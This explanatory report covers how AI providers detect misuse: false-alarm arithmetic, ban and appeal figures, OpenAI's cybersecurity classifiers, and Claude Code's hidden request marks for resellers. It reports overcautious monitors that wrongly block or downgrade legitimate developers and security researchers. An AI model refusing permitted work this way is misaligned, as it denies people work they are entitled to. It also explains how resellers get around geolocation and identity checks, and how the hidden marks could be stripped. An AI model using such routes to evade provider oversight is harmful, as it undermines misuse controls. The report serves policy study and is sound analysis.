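Suppose that 10,000 cloud accounts have never used AI. In one month, staff at 200 of them switch it on, and intruders do so in four others. If the provider flags every first use, about 2% of its flags will be correct. If it flags only first uses that come from an unfamiliar address and include an immediate request for more processors, it might catch three of the four intrusions and flag two of the 200 legitimate cases, so 60% of its flags would be correct. The account's owner can do better than either rule by asking colleagues whether anyone switched AI on, and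 the provider can prompt this by contacting the owner before it raises the account's processor limit.

The alarm comes after the break-in, too late to protect the account, but it can still limit the bill and may come before the intruder uses the models against anyone else. Mitchell does not report how long the intruder had access before somebody noticed, so the lead time in this case is unknown. Google says it disabled accounts and other assets in several of the campaigns it describes.

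A company that already uses AI heavily may not notice an intruder's requests among its own. It has to look for changes in volume, hours of use or choice of model, but these also change when a team starts a new project.

Mitchell reports that Google found average marketplace prices for AI-related accounts had more than doubled during 2026, which gives thieves good reason to keep trying. Some malware now searches for the configuration files of coding assistants, which may contain access keys in plain text. Much of this access goes to resellers, so a theft is often weak evidence of what the eventual user intends.

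### Servers left open

An intruder may not need a credential. People who run open-weight models on their own hardware often use software that accepts requests over a network. If the owner leaves it reachable from the internet without a password, anyone who finds it can use the model. The owner pays for the electricity, and no AI provider sees the prompts.

The owner is usually the only person who could notice the theft. The server's log, if it keeps one, would show requests from unfamiliar addresses. The free readings that Rahman and Tajdari used would show the processor working hard when nobody in the office was using it. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues tried a similar method against another kind of computing theft, using processors' performance counters to find hidden cryptocurrency mining.

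Internet-wide scans, like those that find attackers' control servers, can also find open model servers. A security team that finds one can warn its owner, who can close it in minutes. Criminals can run the same scans, so the warning has to reach the owner before they find the server.

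## False alarms and the cost of acting on them

Warning someone that their model server is open to strangers does almost no harm, even if they left it open on purpose. Acting against an AI account on a false alarm does more harm, because the user loses a tool they may use every day. The number of innocent people affected depends mainly on how rare serious campaigns are.

### Ten million accounts, 100 campaigns

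AI providers don't seem to have published detection and false-positive rates for whole campaigns, so this example uses the rates of PREDATOR, which scores domain names. Suppose an AI provider's account detector matched PREDATOR's 70% detection rate and 0.35% false-positive rate, and that 100 of the provider's ten million accounts belonged to serious campaigns.

The detector would catch 70 of the 100 and wrongly flag 0.35% of the other 9,999,900 accounts, or about 35,000. Only about one in 500 of its flags would be correct. If an analyst spent half an hour on each flagged account, reviewing them all would take about 17,500 hours, or a year's work for ten people. That is 250 hours for each campaign found, assuming the analysts recognise all 70.

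The figure of 100 is invented, but even with 1,000 campaign accounts the precision would be only 2%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy* (Axelsson, 2000) examines false alarms in intrusion detection, which means watching computer systems for break-ins. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people than sick ones. He concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can do, and that the rate required may sometimes be too low to achieve.

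Even a detector that caught all 100 campaign accounts among the ten million could wrongly flag at most 100 others if at least half its flags are to be correct. That is a false-positive rate of 0.001%, 350 times lower than PREDATOR's.

### Adding another signal

A provider can greatly reduce false alarms by requiring two signals instead of one. In the odds form of the formula, each signal multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by *D*/*F*, which is 200 for this detector. The odds start at about 0.00001 and rise to 0.002 after one signal. If a second signal is equally strong and independent, they rise to 0.4, which is a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 29%.

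| Signals required | Campaign accounts caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70 | about 35,000 | 0.2% |
| Two, independent | 49 | about 122 | 29% |
| Three, independent | 34 | fewer than 1 | 99% |
| Two, overlapping | 49 | about 3,500 | 1.4% |

Each extra requirement also loses campaigns, so a provider that insisted on three independent signals would miss two thirds of them.

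Independence means that an innocent account that sets off one signal is no more likely than any other innocent account to set off the other. Real signals are rarely independent, because one harmless circumstance often causes several of them. A traveller who connects through a privacy service may log in from an unfamiliar country, share an address with strangers and pay with a card from somewhere else. A security tester may ask for attack code and scan a network as part of the job. If 10% of the innocent accounts flagged by one signal also set off the other, instead of 0.35%, the extra signal multiplies the odds by only 7, as the last row of the table shows.

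Attackers' signals overlap too, which is useful. If nearly every attacker who triggers one alarm also triggers the other, requiring both loses few campaigns.

Signals from different companies, such as a bank's record of card testing and a provider's record of odd usage, are more likely to be independent. But they still overlap when resellers are involved. A student who buys cheap access may be using an account that the reseller opened with a stolen card and that also carries a stranger's suspicious requests. A provider can measure the overlap by counting how many of the accounts that reviewers cleared after one alarm had also set off the other.

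### When a weak warning is worth acting on

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response is cheap. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged account is malicious, *C* the cost of acting against an innocent user, and *H* the harm that acting against a real attacker averts. On average, acting averts *pH* of harm and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

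act when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose that a campaign would do $1 million of damage. A ban prevents all of it, a review by an analyst prevents half because some campaigns finish before the analyst gets to them, and an extra automated check prevents a tenth. With some invented costs, the thresholds are:

| Action | Cost if wrong (*C*) | Harm averted if right (*H*) | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
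| Extra automated check | $5 | $100,000 | 0.005% |
| Human review | $50 | $500,000 | 0.01% |
| Ban | $5,000 | $1 million | 0.5% |

An account flagged once by the detector has a 0.2% probability of being malicious, which justifies the extra check and the review but not the ban. Banning all the flagged accounts would avert $70 million of damage but cost innocent users $175 million. Running the extra check on them would avert $7 million and cost $175,000.

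With two independent signals, the rule also favours a ban, since it is based only on the total cost and not on who pays it. But the provider would then ban five innocent customers for every two attackers, which few people would consider fair.

*H* is also easy to overestimate, because it is only the harm that the action prevents, not all the harm that the campaign would do. A ban barely hinders an attacker who can quickly switch to other accounts, as Alibaba's operators did. If a ban prevents only 5% of the damage, *H* falls to $50,000 and the threshold for a ban rises to 9%.

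### What the ban figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed 1,700 bans. Before that, bans had fallen from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 690,000 in the first half of 2025.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
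|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1% | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 11% |

Bans rose eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more lenient, but the totals don't show which. The totals also cover every kind of rule-breaking, so they measure how often Anthropic was right that somebody had broken a rule. Very few of the 11.4 million accounts could have belonged to serious campaigns.

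The 42,000 reversals almost certainly undercount the mistakes. A ban is reversed only if the user appeals and Anthropic agrees, and more than 96% of the bans drew no appeal. Account farmers have little reason to appeal because their accounts are disposable, but an innocent person may not bother either if they can easily switch to a rival's model. Someone who doesn't know which signal led to the ban will also struggle to contest it. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users have to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, which excludes anyone who has lost access to it.

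Some reversals may reinstate accounts that were rightly suspended. Most of the reinstatement requests after Twitter's mass suspension were fraudulent, and a few fraudulent requests probably succeed on any platform.

If Anthropic had been wrong about the users who didn't appeal as often as about those who did, about 1.2 million of its bans would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. The true number therefore probably lies between 42,000 and 1.2 million, which would mean that between 89% and 99.6% of the bans were correct.

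### Who reviews the appeal

The result of an appeal also depends on who decides it. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms the right to challenge decisions about their posts and accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, found that the reversal rate was 39% in the second half of 2025 and ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN.

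Users who lose an internal complaint can go to an outside body, but only about one does so for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. These bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided in the second half of 2025. Maynard points out that the data can't show whether this is because stronger cases reach that stage or because platforms judge their own decisions too leniently. The European Commission put the rate at 52% for the first half of the year, so it is not very stable.

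Most of these disputes concern posts and product listings, so the rates don't transfer to AI accounts. They are still a reason for caution about reversal figures that come entirely from a company's own review, as Anthropic's do. RTÉ reports that one of the outside bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and decided more than 10,000. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists only social networks and video services, and no AI providers.

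OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for the first half of 2026 on government requests for user data (including 620 for non-content data) and on reports of child abuse material, but no totals for bans or appeals. *Public Data. Public Sources*, from No AI Lockout, a campaign site for users who have lost access, makes the same comparison. OpenAI does file yearly statistics for the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions, so the total can include people who never lost access.

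### Developers mistaken for hackers

The best documented recent false alarms come from OpenAI's controls on cybersecurity work. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, announced a programme that gives people who verify their identity easier access to these capabilities. OpenAI warned in it that its monitors might affect developers and security professionals while the company was still calibrating them.

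OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the monitoring works. A fast classifier picks out any text about cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then decides whether the text is harmful or high-risk, and OpenAI uses the result to block it, send the user to a weaker model or examine the account. Cybersecurity experts labelled a set of test cases for the slower model:

| Text checked | Detection rate | Precision |
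|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

OpenAI chose these settings to catch more dangerous requests, accepting more false alarms. It also built the test from hard cases, so precision on ordinary traffic could be higher because most cases are easier, or lower because dangerous requests are rarer. A flag counts as correct if the text is risky, whoever wrote it, so flagging a hired tester's request for complex attack code counts as correct even though the tester is doing legitimate work.

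OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms also add to its reviewers' work and create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem that can delay the discovery of real attackers.

Users noticed within a week. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying customer reports that the model suddenly became slower and seemed different on 12 February. The customer's logs showed that an older model was answering. The discussion includes a complaint that this happened even after the identity check.

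In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's guide, Vaughan (2026) counts dozens of similar reports on the project's public issue tracker. Common triggers include security tests and code that handles logins or cookies. One flagged user was tidying the user interface of their own program, and another was preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. Repeated flags could move a user's whole account to the weaker model. Vaughan's August guide, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), adds that a flag carried over into unrelated sessions and that the identity check was sometimes unavailable to people who had been wrongly flagged.

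These complaints don't come from a representative sample of users, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many people it wrongly restricted. The controls have since become much stricter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the July model's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that they can inconvenience harmless users. Without a false-positive rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase consists of attacks.

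### The same people, again and again

The evidence suggests that false alarms tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, because the innocent circumstances that trigger them tend to last. This makes the errors harder to accept than if they were spread evenly. If a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.35% scored every account once a month and its errors fell at random, it would flag about 410,000 of the ten million innocent users at least once in a year, most of them only once. If the errors always fell on the same people, it would flag only 35,000 users, but it would flag each of them every month.

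Security researchers are an obvious example of legitimate users affected by false alarms. Identity programmes suit a tester at an established company better than a student or a freelancer. Hindering these researchers also harms everyone else, because they find and report flaws.

People who share an internet address or an account can also lose access because of each other's behaviour, as can the users of a company that builds its products on an AI model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that suspicious activity can lead OpenAI to cut off the whole organisation temporarily if the company doesn't give it a separate identifier for each user. With identifiers, OpenAI can cut off one user instead. Under the decision rule, if losing access for a week costs each user $200 and the restriction averts $50,000 of harm, acting against one user is worthwhile above a probability of 0.4%. Acting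 against a company with 500 users costs $100,000, which raises the threshold to 67%.

Anthropic's customers may face the same risk. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a developer site, refers to recent reports of a company losing all access to Claude, though this is weak evidence.

The reversal figures leave out false alarms about people in countries that a provider doesn't serve. These users have usually broken the provider's rules, so an appeal would rightly fail. Anthropic, for example, can ban people for signing up from an unsupported location. But many of these users are harmless, like the researchers behind the 187 papers that relied on resellers, and treating their location as evidence of a planned attack raises a false alarm.

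### The price of missing a campaign

Providers have good reasons to accept many false alarms. A developer moved to a weaker model loses some time, whereas a fraud victim can lose their savings. Police figures for the Latvian SIM farm imply an average loss of roughly €2,600 per Austrian case. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes the kinds of accounts OpenAI banned in February, which were used for romance scams, impersonating law firms and US officials, and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. One such account can reach many victims, who never agreed to any provider's terms of service.

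Missed campaigns could also do more damage as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. If a missed campaign could do $100 million of damage instead of $1 million, the threshold for a ban in the example would drop from 0.5% to 0.005%. A single flag would then be enough to justify banning all 35,000 people.

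That conclusion holds only if the alternative to a ban is doing nothing. If refusing the most dangerous requests would prevent nearly as much harm, the little extra harm a ban prevents has to justify its much greater downsides. OpenAI has taken this approach with Astra, which it trained to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

### Steps short of a ban

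Banks already work this way with payment cards. When a purchase looks odd, the issuer can send the cardholder a request to confirm it on their phone, decline that one payment, or block the card and send a new one. The request delays the real cardholder by only seconds, and a thief who has just the card details usually can't answer it.

The method should also work well for stolen API keys and hijacked cloud accounts, because their owners are victims and will be glad to be asked. It should work less well when the account holder is the suspect, because an attacker will claim to be a security tester, as the users behind GTG-1002 did.

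Proof of identity is harder to invent, but failing to provide it isn't strong evidence either. Suppose that 80% of attackers fail an identity check and 10% of innocent users do, because they are busy or don't want to send a passport to an AI company. A failed check then multiplies the odds of malice by 8. This raises the probability of malice from 0.2% to only 1.6% for an account with one flag, but from 29% to 76% for an account with two independent flags. Identity checks are therefore most useful after other evidence has narrowed the list.

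OpenAI's current system has several such steps. On some models, a risky request triggers an extra automated check that delays the answer, and the user can choose to retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI tells users that the check doesn't mean it has found a violation. It can also limit API access for seven days, and customers can ask support to restore it sooner. For persistent violations of its general rules, OpenAI's EU report for 2024 describes an automated system that sends warnings before closing an account, with a human agent reviewing any appeal.

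An automated check costs a developer little only if it is short. After an account makes many risky requests, OpenAI can run the extra check on everything the account sends, including requests unrelated to security, and new risky activity extends the period. Telling OpenAI that one answer was wrongly delayed doesn't lift the check. If the delays cost a developer $500 over several weeks, the threshold for the automated check rises from 0.005% to 0.5%, the same as for a ban.

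Fast appeals can let a provider act on much weaker evidence without doing more harm than it prevents, because they shorten wrongful bans. No AI Lockout reports that Google claimed in November 2025 to have cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers' accounts by over 80% and to be resolving 99% of appeals within 24 hours. Google gave these figures as percentages, so the number of wrongly suspended advertisers is unknown, and an advertiser's account is easier to judge than an AI user's intentions. But if a wrongful ban lasted a day and cost the user $250 instead of $5,000, the probability of misuse needed to justify a ban would fall from 0.5% to 0.025%.

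## Privacy and the law of watching for preparation

Spotting preparation means collecting data on every customer, nearly all of them innocent. A quick appeal can undo a wrongful ban, but it doesn't help customers who are watched and never flagged. The law also limits what a company may collect, keep and share. The domain name industry faced this conflict first, when a European privacy law closed most of the public record of who owned which name.

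### When the domain register closed

Until 2018, anyone could look up the owner of a .com name. ICANN required registrars to publish each buyer's name, postal address, email address and phone number through a lookup service called WHOIS (Krebs on Security, 2018). Buyers could avoid this by using a privacy service, which listed its own details instead of theirs.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Only a week earlier, ICANN instructed registrars to hide the personal data that the law covered and let them hide everyone else's too.

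In *From WHOIS to WHOWAS*, Lu, Liu and colleagues analysed 1.2 billion WHOIS records from 2018 and 2019, covering 267 million domains. More than 85% of the large registrars and registries hid European buyers' details on a large scale, and more than 60% did the same for buyers elsewhere. After talking to ICANN staff and a few registrars, the team concluded that vague instructions and short notice had pushed many companies into hiding everything.

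Aaron, Chapin and colleagues (2021), in *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study*, measured the result on a random sample of 3,000 domains with generic endings:

| What an outsider could find | Before the change | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's identity | 75.7% | 13.5% |
| Only a privacy service's details | 24.3% | 29.2% |
| Redacted details | none | 57.3% |
| No identifiable owner, even after checking the website | 18% | 51.7% |

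One study estimates that only about 11.5% of domains belonged to individuals whom the GDPR protects, so registrars had hidden roughly five times as many registration records as the law required. Microsoft, Facebook, the data seller DomainTools and other users of the register paid for the study but had no say in its design. Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from separate data, so the excess is hard to doubt.

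It is much less clear how much protection the public lost. Lu and colleagues reviewed 51 security papers that used the register and found that 69% needed fields that are now hidden. In *EU GDPR Compliance Implementation Creates Adverse Consequences for Cyber Investigations*, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, another sponsor of the 3,000-domain study, blames ICANN's policies for hampering investigations into terrorism, political influence campaigns and cybercrime. Neither source shows how many more attacks succeeded. Criminals often gave false details, but these were still useful because an investigator who found the same invented phone number on forty domains could connect them.

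Michele Neylon, who heads the Irish registrar Blacknight, made the privacy case in a reply to an article by Jonathan Zhang (2021), whose company sells registration data. Neylon pointed out that nobody had designed WHOIS for the security industry and that collecting data requires a clear legal purpose. This objection holds however useful the data is. The old WHOIS register helped investigators, but it also gave spammers and stalkers the home address of anyone who had set up a website in their own name.

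Some access has since returned. In January 2025 ICANN replaced WHOIS for generic domain endings with a newer system, which can show more to approved users than to the public, according to the data seller WhoisFreaks. Since November 2023 ICANN has also run a trial service that passes requests for hidden details to registrars, which joined voluntarily and decided each request themselves. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, is stricter. Registries and registrars must verify buyers' details, publish those that aren't personal data, such as a company's name, and answer a justified request for the rest within 72 hours.

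Even a legally quick request for a buyer's details may be too slow to stop a phishing campaign. Dutch bank-fraud sites lasted only 40 hours on average, so an investigator who made the request on the first day might get the details after the campaign was over.

Investigators often need to know only which other domains a buyer holds, not the buyer's name. ICANN's batch method recovers part of this information without any buyer's details. A registrar could go further by giving each buyer a random code that outsiders could compare across domains but not trace to a person.

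### Hidden marks in Claude Code

AI companies' customer records were never public. Resellers had also hidden many customers from the AI companies themselves, and in 2026 Anthropic tried to find some of them with a secret signal.

When a reseller's customer sets Claude Code to send its requests to the reseller's address instead of Anthropic's, Anthropic normally receives the reseller's details. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, explains how Anthropic got around this. Thereallo, a web developer, was inspecting the program for privacy problems and found a function that altered the line giving today's date in the text Claude Code sends to the model.

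If the user had set an address other than Anthropic's, the program checked whether the computer's clock was on Shanghai or Urumqi time. It also compared the address with a disguised list of Chinese companies, AI laboratories and known resellers. If the time zone matched, the program wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. It also chose one of four nearly identical-looking apostrophes for "Today's", depending on whether the address was on the list, contained a laboratory's name, both or neither. Together these gave eight combinations, or three bits of information. The reseller has to pass the text on for the model to answer, so the mark could reach Anthropic.

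The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, with first exposing the check and traces it to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026. The release notes didn't mention the check. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed that it was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. Shihipar said the team had since built stronger measures, had been meaning to remove the code, and would do so in the next day's release.

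Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests that US restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models may have prompted the check, but the restrictions can't have done so, since they date from 12 June and the experiment from March.

Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, because the distillation campaigns it reported in February had run through resellers. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many resellers or accounts the marks exposed, so their usefulness is unknown. They didn't prevent Alibaba's distillation campaign, which began in May while they were active, but they may have helped Anthropic trace it.

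Critics objected first to the secrecy. Claude Code can read a developer's files and run commands, and Thereallo argued that hiding a signal in such a tool "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Anthropic's *Data usage* describes the program's routine reporting and how to switch it off, but does not mention the marks. The function Thereallo published didn't check those settings, so it would apparently still have marked users who had opted out.

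They also objected that the check singled out users by region. Anyone working behind a company gateway in Shanghai, including the staff of foreign firms, would have carried the time-zone mark. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that users in China were never supposed to have the product. That reply addresses the complaint about access better than the complaint about secrecy.

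The last objection was that a skilled adversary could easily avoid the check, leaving it to catch "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". Before the exposure this was only partly true, because a reseller who didn't know about the mark had no reason to remove it. Once the function was public, any competent reseller could remove the mark.

A cybersecurity platform run by China's industry ministry warned on 8 July of a "backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and told developers to uninstall or upgrade. The warning went further than the evidence, because the published code sent a few facts about the user's set-up to Anthropic and gave nobody control of the computer. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Alibaba banned the tool for work and cited "back-door risks" in its memo to staff. It also relays a second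 reason from a source, who said Alibaba could face legal trouble if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use.

Thereallo thought Anthropic could have sent an openly documented signal instead. A reseller would have deleted it, so keeping the exact signal secret served a purpose. Anthropic could still have disclosed that it checks for unofficial routes and records the region, without explaining how. It had done something similar that June, when it announced that its Fable 5 model would quietly become less effective for some work on competing models. Willison (2026) quotes the announcement, which said the change would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and believes it was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions. Users then knew that a hidden measure existed and roughly how much traffic it affected, although they couldn't tell when it was being applied.

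Anthropic used the marks for about three months before outsiders published the details. An announcement might have shortened that period, but resellers would still have had to work out what to look for.

### Proving who you are

Customers at least know about identity checks, because they have to take part. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some API customers to verify their organisations before they could use certain advanced models. A representative had to show a government-issued identity document from a country that OpenAI served, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. According to Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would check some new accounts through Persona, an identity-verification company. The user supplies a government-issued document and a live selfie.

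This creates a new risk for honest customers, because an outside company handles images of their passport and face, and they cannot change their face after a leak as they could a password. The GDPR treats a face scan used to identify someone as especially sensitive data, which a company can usually process only with explicit consent. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a break-in at a support contractor may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

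The checks also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no accepted identity document. Others, such as dissidents or researchers studying criminal groups, may have good reason not to attach their names to their questions. Researchers in unsupported countries can't pass at all, and many already buy access from resellers.

A check works against bulk buying mainly by raising the price of an account, as phone verification did on Facebook. Suppose an identity check raised the cost of an AI account from 8 cents, the price of the cheapest phone verification today, to $20. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February cases would then have cost $480,000 instead of about $1,900. A fraudster who needs only one account would still pay the $20.

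Cheap access has continued since the first identity checks began. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes accounts on sale through the shopping site Taobao and on Telegram, although an Anthropic spokesperson counts identity verification among the company's defences. Belanger cites a July 2026 Washington Post finding that subscriptions costing $100 a month were selling for as little as $12. Neither source shows how many of the accounts had passed an identity check, and Anthropic checks only some new accounts. The criminal group that automated passing identity checks at exchanges is stronger evidence that criminals can also create verified accounts in bulk.

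Okta recommends that services require a passkey at sign-up. A passkey is a login credential tied to the user's device, so it doesn't require a name, and Okta argues that requiring one would make mass registration uneconomic. Okta had not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but it sells passkey support, and fraudsters have little reason to try to defeat passkeys while most services accept an email address. Okta also advises providers to replace permanent API keys with ones that expire quickly, which would make a resold or stolen key less valuable without collecting anything about its owner.

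### What a provider may read and pass on

A provider that finds signs of preparation may want to warn a rival, a registrar or the police. The main US statute on this is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It limits what companies that carry or store the public's communications may disclose, but it leaves them largely free to read what they store. Whether it covers a conversation with a chatbot, which has no human recipient, is unsettled. If it does, the rules are roughly:

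| Recipient | Content of prompts and answers | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Another company | With the user's consent, or to protect the provider's own rights or property | Generally allowed |
| US government | With a warrant or the user's consent, to protect the provider's rights or property, or in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury | With a subpoena or court order, or under similar exceptions |

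A provider can give a competitor a list of suspicious internet addresses more freely than it can volunteer the same list to the FBI.

The exception for protecting the provider's property suits distillation, where the provider is the victim, but it fits much less well when the intended victim is somebody else. In the Russian phishing case, the new domain names would have appeared in the group's exchanges with Claude, so they counted as content. A warning to the registrar would have protected the targets' mailboxes rather than Anthropic's property, and a stolen mailbox rarely threatens anyone's life. Another exception lets a provider give police evidence of a crime if it found that evidence by accident, which is hard to claim for a system built to look for it.

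The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 filled much of this gap. It let companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious domain or a piece of malware, despite other laws, once they had removed unrelated personal information. But a romance scam or a fake news site often has no such indicator. Congress also let the act lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November, initially for less than three months.

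In Europe a company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. For security work this is usually "legitimate interest", which means the company must have a real interest, must need the data to serve it, and must show that the effect on people doesn't outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble accepts fraud prevention and network security as such interests, so a provider can probably justify comparing payment cards across accounts. Having staff read the conversations of users with no sign of wrongdoing would be much harder to justify, since a less intrusive method might be enough. The company must also tell people what it collects and why. It can keep its detection rules secret, but putting a hidden mark on a reseller's European customer would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

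Contracts also limit monitoring. Under *Data usage*, Anthropic keeps Claude Code data from business customers for 30 days as standard, and eligible organisations can arrange for it to keep none. It keeps consumers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they let Anthropic train on it. A classifier can still stop a dangerous request from a customer with zero retention, but the provider can't search weeks of that customer's requests for the kind of sustained activity that revealed GTG-1002.

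Governments can also make sharing a condition of doing business. *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, 2026) describes the agreement that ended the June export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and to tell the US government when it found malicious activity. The Commerce Department can restore the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Such a promise doesn't by itself create an exception to the Stored Communications Act, so disclosing the content of conversations presumably still requires one of the routes in the table. But a company under that pressure has reason to interpret the exceptions broadly, and its users can't see how it interprets them.

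AI companies share information with each other, though little about this is public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Anthropic's spokesperson told the Washington Post in July 2026 that the company works closely with other laboratories and government on distillation. OpenAI's tip about an influence operation shows that sharing sometimes leads to a case, but none of this evidence includes a count of signals sent or of accounts closed because of them.

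Competition law also limits how companies can cooperate. US antitrust officials said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among rivals about which customers to refuse would be riskier, especially when some of those customers are competitors, as in the distillation cases. Companies would be safer if they shared the signal but each decided alone whether to refuse a customer.

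### Watching with less data

Some detection methods expose less about customers but also detect less. AI providers don't seem to have published how much less, but results from other fields give some idea.

A provider can look only at metadata and still find many account farms. WeChat caught at least half of its new fake accounts this way. Metadata is much less useful for working out what a customer wants. In the virus-research case, the provider could learn that only from the requests.

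Another approach is to have software summarise conversations so that staff see only groups of similar ones. Anthropic's Clio system, described in 2024, writes a short summary of each conversation without identifying details, groups similar summaries and hides groups that are too small. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. The minimum group size protects privacy but conceals small campaigns. With a minimum of 50 accounts, the Bangladeshi fake-news operation, which had 29, would have stayed hidden unless its conversations were grouped with similar ones from other people.

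Two companies can also compare records without exchanging them in readable form. Each runs its customers' phone numbers through a hash function, which always turns the same number into the same scrambled code, and the companies look for codes that appear on both lists. Simple hashing protects phone numbers poorly, because there are only about ten billion ten-digit numbers and a computer testing a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds. The companies need a secret key that neither can misuse, or a protocol that reveals only the matches. Even then, the method finds only exact matches, so it would miss an attacker who used a different number at each company.

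Anthropic uses a simple form of minimal disclosure for a different purpose. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends Anthropic the site's hostname, but not the full address or the page's contents, to check against a blocklist. This check can't identify a single malicious page on a hacked but otherwise legitimate site.

Deleting data quickly is the privacy protection whose harm to early warning has been measured best. The merchants who sold Twitter accounts held them for a median of 31 days, so a platform that erased sign-up records after 30 days would have lost the records of at least half the accounts before anyone could misuse them. Avgetidis and colleagues found that checking for past contact with spies' servers requires records that go back much further. A 30-day log would no longer have covered the Russian drone team's sign-ups by the time the team began work on its swarm.

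A provider can reduce this loss by deleting the text and keeping a classifier's score. Anthropic's 2025 privacy terms allowed it to keep for up to two years any prompts and answers it had flagged as violations, and to keep the scores for up to seven. Scores can show that an account made forty risky requests in the spring. But an investigator who later doubts the classifier can't determine from the scores whether those requests came from an attacker or a security student.
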